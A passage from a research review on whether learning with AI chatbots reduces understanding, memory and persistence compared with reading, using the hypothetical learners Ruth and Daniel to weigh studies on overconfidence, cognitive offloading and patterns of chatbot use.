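The researchers also told people what to learn. Yang's and Taneja's participants had lists of objectives, VanLehn's had questions to answer, and Alavi's chatbot had to mention every fact. This is sensible for a fair comparison, but it removes one of the main differences between Ruth and Daniel. A worksheet that listed "the two loops of the circulation" as an objective would have led Daniel to ask about a topic he might otherwise have missed.

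An experiment with whole books would be expensive. At Matuschak's figure of six to nine hours per book, detecting an effect of 0.2 with 400 people in each group would mean paying for 2,400 to 3,600 hours of reading, plus similar time for the chatbot users. Researchers would also have to persuade everyone to come back for the test.

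## Ease and the misjudgment of one's own understanding

The third step of the argument against chatbots is that users do not make up for the work a chatbot saves them. They may not realise they need to. Daniel has to decide for himself when he has studied the heart enough, and if a clear answer makes him think he understands it, he will probably stop studying.

### Why easy material feels learned

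Fluency is how easy something feels to take in. A judgment of learning is a person's estimate of how well they will remember or use something later. People can't observe the strength of a memory directly, so they base these estimates on clues such as fluency. Fluency can mislead them, since an explanation may be easy to follow only because its author did the hard thinking.

In 2005 the psychologists Asher Koriat and Robert Bjork found that people tend to be overconfident about what they will remember when they study two words together but will see only one of them on the test. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites this research to argue that students may give their highest ratings to AI tutors that spare them useful struggle. Daniel is in a similar position when he judges his knowledge of valves with the chatbot's answer still on the screen.

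The illusion of explanatory depth is the tendency to overestimate how well one can explain how something works. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described it in 2002, after asking people to rate their understanding of devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write an explanation. According to *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, the illusion is especially common with causal knowledge, and producing a causal explanation can correct it. The illusion isn't specific to chatbots. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) found that people who knew little overestimated their understanding after watching an explainer video, and that demanding tasks afterwards seemed to make their judgments more accurate.

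Overestimating what one has learned is different from learning less. Suppose Ruth reads a long text, Daniel uses a chatbot, and each expects to get 16 questions out of 20 right. If Ruth gets 15 and Daniel gets 12, he has learned less and has also misjudged himself more. If both get 12, they have learned the same amount and are equally overconfident. If Daniel instead expects 18 and both get 15, he is more overconfident than Ruth but has learned as much. His overconfidence would then do harm only if it led him to skip further study.

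### Students who learned more but felt they learned less

The clearest evidence that ease can mislead students comes from physics classes at Harvard. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared polished lectures with active classes, in which students tried to solve problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. Both kinds of class used the same handouts and solutions. Each of the 149 students took one class of each kind, on different topics, and the researchers randomly assigned which topic each student learned actively.

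After each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and then took a 12-question multiple-choice test. In the active classes, they scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. Of the 17 students interviewed, 15 described the active classes as disjointed and 14 mentioned frustration or confusion. Students felt they had learned more when they thought the instructor taught effectively, which they took to mean clearly and smoothly. When the researchers controlled for this, the type of class no longer predicted how much students felt they had learned.

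The test came immediately, so it did not measure retention. Lectures also differ from chatbots, although both can present a finished solution that the learner only has to follow. The pupils who preferred a chatbot but learned more from notes may have made a similar mistake, and so may the text-only chatbot users who found their tool engaging but had the lowest average scores. But people can enjoy a tool without thinking they have learned much from it.

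Deslauriers and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people watched a five-minute video of either a fluent speaker or a hesitant one who avoided eye contact. People who saw the fluent speaker expected to remember more, but both groups remembered the same amount.

The mistake may be correctable. In another physics course, the instructor gave a 20-minute talk on why active learning can feel less effective than it is. By the end of the term, over 65% of students said they felt better about its effectiveness, though they had also had months to get used to it.

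### Searching the internet and feeling knowledgeable

In 2015, before psychologists turned their concern about search engines to chatbots, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil published nine experiments on whether people mistake information on the internet for their own knowledge. As Medical Xpress (2015) describes, participants first considered questions such as "How do zippers work?", with some looking up the explanations online and others instructed not to. Then they rated their ability to answer other questions. People who had searched gave themselves higher ratings, even on unrelated subjects and after failed searches.

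Searching for information about zips doesn't teach people about tornadoes, so new knowledge can't explain the higher ratings. But Fisher, Goddu and Keil didn't check whether people could answer the questions. Mattes and Pieschl (2022) point out in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks* that the 2015 experiments therefore couldn't show that anyone was overconfident.

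Mattes and Pieschl had 166 people write answers to questions, including Daniel's first one, how the heart pumps blood. People rated their confidence on a seven-point scale before and after writing, and independent raters scored the answers. Confidence before writing exceeded scores by an average of 0.60 points with the internet and 0.25 points without it. The difference was small (*d* = 0.19) and statistically significant only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in one direction. People also had the internet while they wrote, so the result concerns how well they answered with its help.

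Their judgments became more accurate when they could see how the raters would score the answers. So some apparent overconfidence may come from having a lower standard for a good explanation than the raters had. Daniel could be right that he understands the heart well enough for a dinner conversation and still fail a biology test.

Other attempts to repeat the 2015 result have had mixed success. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, found in four experiments that people who searched for explanations rated their ability higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. Bittner and Storm (2021), in *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments*, found no conclusive evidence of an effect. A review of research on self-assessment, *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining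 physicians’ medical expertise*, lists several studies that support the effect and one that doesn't. It also notes that books can create the same illusion, so Ruth may be overconfident too if she judges herself with her chapter open.

In five experiments reported in *Information without knowledge*, Fisher, Smiley and Grillo had people study for a quiz either by searching online or by receiving the same information directly. The searchers scored lower but were at least as confident that they had mastered the material. This complicates the argument against chatbots, because the people who had to find the information themselves learned less than those who were given it. Melumad and Yun found the reverse when they measured the advice people wrote, but the quiz is a more direct test of what people remembered.

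### What chatbot users think they know

The evidence on chatbots is newer and less consistent. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) randomly assigned 85 students and recent graduates to an ordinary chatbot or one of three chatbots designed to make them think. Participants spent six to eight minutes learning an academic concept, then rated their understanding and answered an open question about it.

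| Chatbot | Own rating of understanding (out of 5) | Graded understanding (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.65 | 1.90 |
| Asked users to explain the answer in their own words | 4.32 | 2.36 |

Users of the ordinary chatbot felt they understood the concept better but did worse on the question. Eleftheriou and colleagues call this overconfidence, which is plausible, but the difference in grades was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The two scales also measure different things, since someone who rates their understanding a five isn't necessarily predicting full marks. The study had no group without AI, so it can't rule out that textbook readers would have been just as overconfident.

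In *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, Aslanov (2025) reports that using ChatGPT increased the illusion of explanatory depth among 102 university students. Aslanov measured the illusion as the gap between how well students thought they could explain something and how they later rated their own explanation. This measure avoids the problem of mismatched scales, but both ratings come from the students themselves.

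A larger experiment found no such effect. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI predicted they would get 37.2% of a test right, and students without it predicted 37.8%. The actual average was 51.2%, so both groups were underconfident. Access to AI raised scores by 3.9 percentage points. Students with access estimated the benefit at 3.0 points, while those without it thought AI would have raised their scores by 25.5 points. Experience with AI seems to have made students' estimates of its benefit more realistic.

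Ballotti (2026), in *AI Assistance and Metacognitive Calibration*, also looked for overconfidence and didn't find it. Students watched a statistics lecture and then practised problems with constant AI access, delayed access or none. Those with constant access expected lower scores on a test without AI than those with no access did, and practising with AI did harm test results.

In *Generative AI-Assisted Learning* (Lepennetier, Fleury and colleagues, 2026), engineering and computer science students learned how wind turbines work from an 18-page PDF or by talking to a chatbot. The method had only a weak effect on the gap between students' judgments of their learning and their scores for memory, and no effect on the gap for transfer. A third group had to explain the subject to themselves before using the chatbot. The researchers expected this to help, but these students did worse on transfer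 than both other groups, especially if the subject was unfamiliar. For them, explaining it first may have been an undesirable difficulty.

Fernandes and colleagues gave people logic problems like those in the US law school admission test and let them use ChatGPT. According to PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, participants thought they had solved about 17 out of 20 problems but had solved about 13. They still solved about three more than an earlier group without AI. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* adds that participants usually sent the chatbot only one message. The experiment measured how well people judged the answers they gave with ChatGPT's help, but did not test what they could do afterwards without it.

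These people may have lacked a clue that learners usually have. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that a novice's essay used to read like one, whereas AI can make it look like an expert's. If Daniel wrote a confused page about the heart by himself, he could notice the confusion when he read it, but he would not see it in a polished page written with a chatbot.

### "Metacognitive laziness"

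Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, such as planning how to study or checking whether one has understood. *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses "metacognitive laziness" to mean relying on AI to do this planning and checking. This differs from misjudging one's own understanding, because the learner never makes a judgment of learning.

The researchers gave 117 university students two hours to read about AI and teaching methods and write an essay in English, their second language, then an hour to revise it. They randomly assigned the students to four groups: 35 could consult ChatGPT, 25 could chat with an expert in academic writing, 27 had software that checked their writing, and 30 had no extra help.

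The ChatGPT users' essays improved by about two points more than those of any other group. But the groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned about AI in education, or on a transfer test about AI in healthcare. ChatGPT users also rated their competence and effort about the same as students without help did, so there is no sign that the better essays made them feel more capable.

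The evidence for laziness comes from records of clicks and keystrokes. ChatGPT users tended to move back and forth between the chatbot and their essay, while students without help more often went from revising to the reading materials or the instructions. Fan and colleagues infer that ChatGPT users were leaving the checking to the chatbot. They also noticed some students pasting in its text. However, ChatGPT users looked at the instructions and marking criteria more often than students without help did, and the two groups did not differ in planning or monitoring.

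The records also can't show what people were thinking. If a student asked ChatGPT whether her essay met the criteria, the researchers counted this as using ChatGPT, even though she was evaluating her work. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no targeted measure of metacognitive laziness. The groups had spent two hours with the same materials before the extra help began, which left little time for differences in knowledge to develop. The experiment makes laziness a reasonable hypothesis about the third step, but it doesn't show that laziness reduced learning.

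### When less effort is better

The ease of using a chatbot could also be a benefit. Cognitive load theory, developed by the psychologist John Sweller in the 1980s, distinguishes the effort caused by how material is presented from the effort caused by the material itself. If Ruth has a diagram of the heart on one page and its labels on another, she has to keep turning back, which uses working memory without teaching her anything about the heart. This is called extraneous load. Intrinsic load is the difficulty of the material itself, such as having to think about four chambers and two loops at once, and it is lower for people who already know part of the material. Many researchers call the effort that goes into understanding the material germane load.

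The theory predicts that removing extraneous load helps, as long as the learner uses the freed capacity to think about the material. The table uses invented numbers to show why a general question about effort can't show whether the learner does this.

| Learner | Effort spent on the presentation | Effort spent on the material | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Daniel, if the chatbot saves him searching | 0 | 4 | 4 |
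| Daniel, if the chatbot saves him thinking | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Daniel would report half as much effort as Ruth in both cases, but would probably learn much less in the second. Results from real studies are mixed. In Stadler's study, ChatGPT users reported less effort than Google users and gave weaker justifications. In the quiz experiments by Fisher, Smiley and Grillo, people who didn't have to search did better. Eleftheriou's four groups reported similar workloads on a logic puzzle, although users of one redesigned chatbot scored much higher than users of the ordinary one.

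To tell wasted effort from useful effort, researchers would have to vary the two separately. They could give one group a text with the relevant passages marked, which saves searching, and another a text that spells out every inference, which saves thinking. A third group would get neither help and a fourth would get both. If marking the passages left scores on a delayed, unaided test the same or better, the searching was probably wasted effort. If spelling out the inferences lowered scores, working them out was useful. The researchers would also need to find out what people already knew, because an inference that is good practice for one reader may be impossible for another.

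To measure overconfidence, researchers need people to predict their results in the same units as the test, such as how many of 20 questions they expect to answer correctly next week without the chatbot. Researchers rarely ask for such a prediction. *Metacognition in AI-Supported Second Language Learning*, a review of 60 studies, found only one that measured how accurately learners judged themselves, and that study didn't use generative AI.

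However, people who predict their scores more accurately have not necessarily learned more. In *Testing before learning*, people who had only copied the material estimated their score at 47% and got 53%, while people who had taken a practice test after studying estimated 45% and got 66%.

A study of the third step would also have to let people decide when to stop. If Daniel expects 18 and gets 12, he is overconfident, but he may have planned to study again the next day anyway. Researchers could ask chatbot users and readers to predict their scores, offer both groups more study time, and see whether those who overestimate their scores most are also the ones who decline it.

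## Leaving memory and thinking to the tool

Daniel might know that he hasn't learned how heart valves work, and not mind, because he can ask the chatbot again tomorrow. Relying on it like this is a form of offloading, which means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work a task requires. The usual definition comes from a 2016 article by the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert, and it covers much more than chatbots. *Individual differences in cognitive offloading* gives the examples of putting a doctor's appointment in a phone's calendar and setting an alarm for a cake in the oven.

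A calendar only stores facts, but people can also rely on a tool to find facts or reason with them. Suppose Ruth and Daniel each want to know whether their father, who is 70 and has just climbed the stairs, should worry about a blood pressure of 150 over 95. Ruth's textbook gives the normal range, so she doesn't have to memorise it, but she has to find the page and work out what the reading means for him. Daniel can type the same details into a chatbot and get a conclusion.

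| Tool | Stores facts | Finds the relevant ones | Reasons with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook | Yes | No | No |
| Textbook | Yes | Partly, through headings and an index | Only on questions the author foresaw |
| Search engine | Yes, on other people's pages | Mostly | No |
| Chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes, on whatever the user asks |

*Get the unbalance right* reports that research on reminders has repeatedly found that people often offload more than they need to, and that they offload more if they were allowed to earlier. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, note that people also rely on tools more when doing so takes less time or effort. Using a chatbot takes very little of either.

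### Facts that a computer will keep

In 2011, Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published the best-known experiments on storing facts. In one of them, people typed trivia statements, such as "an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain", into a computer. Those who believed the computer would save the statements later recalled fewer of them than those who believed it would erase them. Telling people to remember the statements made no significant difference.

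In another experiment, the computer appeared to save each statement in one of six folders with names like FACTS and DATA. People remembered the right folder about half the time but recalled only about a quarter of the statements. Sparrow and her colleagues concluded that people remember where to find information better than the information itself. But the comparison favored the folders, because the question about the folder reminded people of the statement, and a guess would have been right one time in six.

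The press called this the Google effect, but The Psychologist pointed out that the study didn't involve the internet. It suggested that writing the statements in a notebook or telling them to a friend might have had a similar result. If so, the effect would also apply to facts Ruth leaves in her textbook.

Attempts to repeat these results have had mixed success. Sparrow and her colleagues had also found that after difficult trivia questions, people were slower to name the colour of words related to the internet, as if they were already thinking of looking up the answers. Two attempts to repeat this failed, and Sparrow objected to their design. Hesselmann (2020) tried again in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* and also found no conclusive evidence of the effect.

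The saving experiments have held up better. *Internet use, users, and cognition* reports that people again recalled more statements when they believed the computer had erased them, but did not remember folders significantly better than statements. In 2021 Schooler and Storm found that people remembered saved information less well only if they had reason to trust the saving. The evidence is therefore fairly good that people remember less of what they expect to have later, but weak that they remember its location instead. Daniel hardly needs to remember a location anyway, because the chatbot is always in the same place.

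Offloading one thing can also help people learn another. In 2015 Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone had people study a list of words in a computer file, save or close the file, and then study a second list. People recalled more of the second list if they had saved the first. *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments* describes this as reduced proactive interference, the tendency of older material to make newer material harder to remember. The benefit disappeared when saving was unreliable or when the first file was too short to interfere much.

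Unrelated words only interfere with each other in memory, but knowing one part of a subject often helps with learning another. Daniel may find it easier to learn about the circulation if he forgets a list of drug doses, but he will probably find it harder if he forgets what the heart's chambers do.

Grinschgl and her colleagues tested whether people can offload information to a screen and still remember it. Participants copied coloured patterns and could look back at the original. When the researchers made looking back slower, people did it less, copied less efficiently and remembered the patterns better. When people could choose how much to look back, offloading still harmed their memory, even if they knew about the memory test in advance. But when the researchers made people offload as much as possible and told them about the test, they remembered almost as well as if they hadn't offloaded.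 One explanation is that they used the mental capacity freed by offloading to memorise the patterns. Relying on a tool therefore doesn't have to harm memory if the person also sets out to learn.

### Remembering work that the tool did

People in the saving experiments read and typed each fact themselves, but a chatbot can do more of the task for them. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) tested what computer science students remember when it does. The students had up to 30 minutes to solve three short programming problems. Of the 55 students analysed, 29 had ChatGPT and 26 had Google with its AI features switched off.

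Afterwards the students answered ten open questions about the tasks without seeing their code. Some were about general programming concepts and others were about the details of the solutions. The students answered the same questions again 48 hours later.

| Measure | Web search | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the code, with the tool | 69% | 89% |
| Recall immediately afterwards | 53% | 41% |
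| Recall after 48 hours | 52% | 39% |
| Accurately recalled a line of their code immediately | 85% | 48% |
| Share of the code they considered their own | 81% | 45% |
| Average time on the problems | 24 minutes | 16 minutes |

ChatGPT users wrote better programs but remembered less about them. The difference in recall was fairly large, both immediately (*g* = 0.71) and after 48 hours (*g* = 0.77).

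The two groups forgot at about the same rate, losing one and two percentage points. The gap was therefore already there when the session ended, which suggests that ChatGPT users had learned less rather than forgotten faster. The immediate test probably helped both groups retain what they knew, so the experiment is weak evidence of how fast students forget without a test.

Study time could explain part of the gap, because the web searchers worked about 50% longer. Bergh and Vassar chose not to adjust for this, because ChatGPT was the reason its users finished sooner. That makes sense for measuring what happens to students who use ChatGPT, but it leaves open whether they would have remembered as much as the web searchers if they had spent the remaining eight minutes studying the code.

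Fifteen of the ChatGPT users pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the solution, while 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. Bergh and Vassar do not report recall separately for these two groups, so the average of 39% may hide a large difference between them. The test also favoured people who had written their own code, since its questions were about details of the solutions. An earlier experiment with beginners learning Python found no significant effect of AI on retention, either immediately or a week later.

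### Essays, quotations and brain activity

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) studied essays instead of code and also measured brain activity. The study divided 54 people into three groups of 18. One group wrote short essays with ChatGPT, one with Google, and one with neither. Everyone wrote three essays in separate sessions, with 20 minutes for each. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had used no tools wrote with it.

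After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two in each of the other groups. ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays. This resembles the programming result. A simple explanation for both is the generation effect, in which people remember words they produced better than words they only read.

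The brain measurements attracted more attention. Participants wore caps with electrodes that recorded small voltage changes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). The researchers used the recordings to estimate connectivity, meaning how closely the activity at one electrode was related to the activity at another. Connectivity was strongest in people without tools, weaker in Google users and weakest in ChatGPT users. Former ChatGPT users still had weaker connectivity than people who had written without tools from the start.

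Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, criticise the sample and the analysis. They estimate that the design needed about 159 people for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Some comparisons between essay topics relied on only two to four essays per group. The fourth session had only 18 people in total, and they were writing again on earlier topics, so practice might explain some of the changes.

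The EEG analysis involved up to 1,000 statistical tests, and Stanković and colleagues could not tell how the researchers had chosen the tests or whether they had corrected properly for running so many. Without correction, 1,000 tests at the usual 5% level would produce about 50 significant results even if the groups did not differ. A connection counted as significant if it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer significant connections did not necessarily have less active brains.

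Even a reliable difference in connectivity would be hard to interpret. Kosmyna told Scientific American that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad, because it can reflect deeper engagement, inefficient thinking or overload. According to the website for *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, EEG also cannot precisely locate activity in deep brain regions such as the hippocampus, which is important for forming memories. The recordings therefore can't show that ChatGPT users were storing less.

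Stanković and colleagues also doubt that quoting one sentence is a good test of learning, since understanding the argument matters more. Kosmyna and colleagues asked participants about their arguments but did not report the results. The Google users could quote as well as people without tools, which does not fit well with the idea that memory gets worse as people rely more on outside help. It would make sense if memory depended on whether people wrote the sentences themselves.

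### Giving up on the next problem

The programming and essay studies tested memory for work that people had done with a chatbot. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested how well people handle new problems just after losing a chatbot's help. They recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading. In each, some participants could get answers from a GPT-5-based assistant beside the problems, until the researchers removed it for the last three. Anyone could skip a problem, and pay didn't depend on correct answers.

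The reading experiment is the most relevant here. Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 104 people to have access to the AI and 97 to work without it. Each problem consisted of two short texts and a multiple-choice question about how one text's author would respond to the other text. In one problem, the first text suggests that self-healing concrete could soon make bridges last longer, and the second explains that nobody knows whether it would work away from seawater. The right answer is that the first text is too optimistic.

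Everyone did one problem without help, then five more. During these five, the AI group could ask the assistant anything, and it already had the texts, the question and the four possible answers. The other group had a panel of general tips, such as reading the question first. For the last three problems, the researchers removed both the assistant and the panel, so that both groups lost something. They excluded people who failed an attention check or got the first problem wrong, which left 85 people in the AI group and 83 in the other.

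| Last three problems, without help | Solved after using AI | Solved without AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |
| Fractions, first experiment (305) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |

For reading, the differences in solving and skipping both had a *d* of 0.42. The 95% confidence interval for solving was 0.11 to 0.73, so the effect could be small or fairly large. Liu and colleagues had excluded slightly more people from the AI group at the start, but the result remained when they also removed the two AI users with the lowest scores.

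If skipped problems count as wrong, giving up explains only about half of the reading gap. People who had used AI skipped seven percentage points more of the problems than the others did and answered about six points more incorrectly. On the problems they attempted, they were right about 83% of the time, compared with about 90% for the others.

The first fractions experiment has a flaw that probably exaggerates its result. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. That removed 43 people from the group without AI but only six from the AI group, where even someone who couldn't add fractions could get correct answers from the assistant. The second experiment tested people before any help was available. In that experiment, the difference in solving fell to six points and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

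In the second experiment, 61% of AI users said they had mainly asked for answers. They later solved 65% of the test problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or explanations and 89% for people who had not used the AI. The groups had done about equally well beforehand. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who ignored it may have been more determined.

Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder afterwards. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. People may also have resented losing a useful assistant more than they would have resented losing a panel of tips. They also had little reason to keep trying, because they were paid the same whatever they answered.

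None of the experiments tested anyone hours or days later. Ten minutes with an assistant is unlikely to have damaged anyone's ability to read, so the results fit a short-lived loss of effort or practice better than a lasting loss of skill. They also don't show what people remembered from the texts, because each problem used new texts. They do support the third step of the argument against chatbots, that users don't make up for the work the chatbot saves them, since people put in less work when they had to work without the assistant. The experiments don't show whether this builds up over months, for example in pupils who use AI for their homework.

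### Is the tool part of the mind?

In all these studies, researchers took the tool away before testing people. Some philosophers would object that this is like testing someone after removing part of their memory. In their 1998 article *The Extended Mind*, Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address. Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto's notebook does the same job for him as Inga's memory does for her, so he believes the museum is at that address even before he looks it up.

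They don't think everything within reach is part of a person's mind. Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts it without checking, and he wrote down the information himself after accepting it as true. A chatbot is nearly as easy to consult, but Daniel has never seen most of what it might tell him, so he hasn't accepted it as true. Its answers can also be wrong or change from one day to the next, so he shouldn't trust them without checking. If he checks them, he is doing something closer to consulting an adviser than remembering.

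In *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, a 2025 article that discusses chatbots, Clark argues that people have always thought with the help of tools and that it is a mistake to treat the unaided brain as the real thinker. One of his examples is the board game Go, where people's own moves became more original after programs began to beat the best human players, and not just because people copied the programs. Clark accepts that people need to become better at judging when to trust AI.

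On this view, the programming students who scored 89% with ChatGPT were better programmers than those who scored 69% without it, as long as they still had ChatGPT. How convincing this is depends on the kind of knowledge the students leave to the tool.

Daniel can always look up a fact such as the normal resting heart rate for adults (about 60 to 100 beats a minute). He rarely needs it, can find it in seconds, and can understand it without knowing much else. Forgetting it does him little harm, and Storm and Stone's experiment suggests that not having to remember it could help him learn something else. The extended-mind reply works well here, provided he realises when he needs the fact and has time to ask. He wouldn't have time to look up how to do chest compressions if someone collapsed in front of him.

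The reply is weaker for knowledge that Daniel needs to understand the next answer. Suppose he reads in a chatbot's answer that a leaking mitral valve raises the pressure in the left atrium, which pushes fluid into the lungs. If he doesn't know what an atrium is or where the lungs' blood goes, he can ask. But he then has to hold the explanations in mind while he rereads the original sentence, and working memory is small. In Kintsch's model, understanding also depends on related knowledge coming to mind while a person reads. Knowledge that exists only in the chatbot can't come to mind, and Daniel may not notice that it is missing.

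Liu and colleagues make a similar argument about fractions, which they regard as a prerequisite for algebra. Someone who has left fractions to AI may later see this equation and its solution:

*x*/3 + *x*/4 = 7, so 4*x* + 3*x* = 84, so *x* = 12

The step in the middle comes from multiplying everything by 12, the common denominator. Someone who understands fractions can follow it quickly, but someone who doesn't won't see where the 84 comes from. The chatbot can still give that person the correct answer, so together they can solve the equation. But the person can't tell whether the solution makes sense, and Clark himself thinks that people need to judge when to trust AI.

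As a defender of the extended mind could reply, the chatbot can explain common denominators too, and anything else the person doesn't know. But the explanation helps only if the person learns it, at least for long enough to follow the next step. Relearning it for every equation is slow, so to make faster progress the person has to remember it instead of leaving it to the tool.

It is also hard to know in advance which facts will be prerequisites. Daniel can safely forget what an atrium is if he only wants to know whether to call a doctor, but he will need to know it for almost every answer if he goes on to ask about heart failure, irregular heartbeats and pacemakers.

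## How habits of use change what is learned

In the second fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who mainly asked the assistant for answers later solved fewer problems alone than people who asked it for hints or explanations. Asking for hints or explanations instead might remove much of the harm if the type of request caused this gap, but it might help little if the gap came from existing differences between the people in each group.

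### Five patterns of use

A pattern of use is a recurring way of working with a chatbot. Daniel could study the heart with his chatbot in at least five ways.

| Pattern | Sample prompt | What Daniel still does himself |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the answer | "Why does a leaking mitral valve make people breathless? Give me two sentences for my worksheet." | Copies the reply |
| Asking for a summary | "Summarise this chapter on the circulation in five sentences." | Reads the main points |
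| Asking for an explanation | "I see that the valve leaks, but why does that affect the lungs?" | Follows the reasoning |
| Checking his own explanation | "Here is how I think blood gets from the lungs to the rest of the body. What have I got wrong or left out?" | Produces an explanation and repairs it |
| Asking to be tested | "Ask me five questions about heart valves, one at a time, and don't correct me until I've answered." | Recalls the material |

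If Daniel checks his own explanation or asks for a test, he has to generate or recall something, and both improved memory in experiments done long before chatbots existed. If he asks for an answer or a summary, he does neither unless he adds that step himself. Asking for an explanation is harder to classify. In the table's example, Daniel has worked out exactly what he doesn't understand before he asks, but he could also type "explain heart valves" without thinking and only skim the reply.

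People seldom seem to ask chatbots to test them, and the English pupils who studied history passages hardly ever did. Researchers therefore know most about how asking for answers differs from asking for explanations.

### In place of practice or alongside it

*AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) studied two ways of using a chatbot while learning to program: in place of practice, as when a student types "complete the function hypotenuse", and alongside practice, as when a student types "explain what the str() function does".

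In two laboratory experiments, students at a German university, nearly all beginners, had 45 minutes for a lesson in the programming language Python. The lesson had 24 parts, each with an explanation, an example and an exercise. The researchers randomly chose who could use GPT-3.5 during the lesson. Everyone took a 20-question test before the lesson and a similar one right after it, both without AI.

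During the first experiment, Lehmann and colleagues noticed that the laboratory's software was blocking copy and paste, which they had not intended. They ran the experiment again three weeks later with copy and paste working.

| | Blocked: no AI | Blocked: AI | Working: no AI | Working: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises solved in the lesson (of 24) | 15.1 | 16.3 | 14.3 | 18.0 |
| Improvement on the test (of 20) | 4.8 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
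| Messages to the chatbot per person | – | 4.5 | – | 7.7 |
| Messages asking for solutions | – | 42% | – | 64% |
| Messages asking for explanations | – | 31% | – | 18% |

Access to AI made no significant difference to students' improvement in either experiment. But when students could copy and paste, they each asked for about three more solutions and did not ask for more explanations. They made 42% of these requests for solutions without having tried the exercise.

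Being able to copy and paste helped AI users get through 1.7 more exercises. But among students who had solved the same number of exercises, those who could copy and paste got about 1.4 fewer questions right on the final test. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that asking for solutions lets people cover more topics but understand each one less. Asking for explanations was associated with better understanding of each topic, but not with higher overall scores.

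The figure of 1.4 calls for some caution because it compares a student who reached 18 exercises by pasting in some of the solutions with one who did so mostly unaided. The second student was probably quicker at programming to begin with. Adjusting for scores on the first test can't fully correct for this, since most students knew almost no Python and scored only three or four out of 20.

In these experiments the researchers assigned access to AI, but the students chose what to ask. The change in copy and paste comes closer to assigning a pattern of use, because the students didn't choose it. Lehmann and colleagues did not randomly assign people to one experiment or the other, but they drew them from the same pool, and the groups without AI did about equally well in both experiments.

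A field study followed 113 students in two graduate programming courses at a Dutch university in 2023. To estimate who had copied from ChatGPT, the researchers compared each homework answer with 50 ChatGPT solutions. Students whose earlier answers looked more like ChatGPT's got lower grades on later questions.

Weaker students may simply copy more, so the researchers also used ChatGPT outages, which forced students who happened to be working to manage without it, whatever their ability or motivation. With this method, submitting one solution identical to ChatGPT's lowered grades on later questions by 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1. At that rate, ten copied solutions would lower grades by 0.6, which is hard to believe when the average grade was 0.95, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. The later questions were also homework, so the grades don't show what students could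 do in an exam.

### Explanations or ready-made text

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes tested students again a week after they studied a topic. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the US up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Everyone had a short introductory text and could search the web. About half the students, chosen at random, could also use AI and had ChatGPT already open on their screens. About two-thirds of that group used AI.

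Students without AI got 56.3% of the questions right on an immediate test, and access to AI raised this by 6.7 percentage points. About a week later, students without AI got 49.5%, and those who had been given access were still 5.1 points ahead. Both gains equal 0.27 standard deviations. (The later gain is 3.9 points in another version of the paper.) In the later session, all the students also wrote a second essay without AI, and those who had used AI the first time wrote more clearly and kept closer to the question.

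Cheating may explain some of the first gain. Students with access to AI were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules on the first test, and Contractor and Reyes calculate that this could explain up to a third of those students' advantage.

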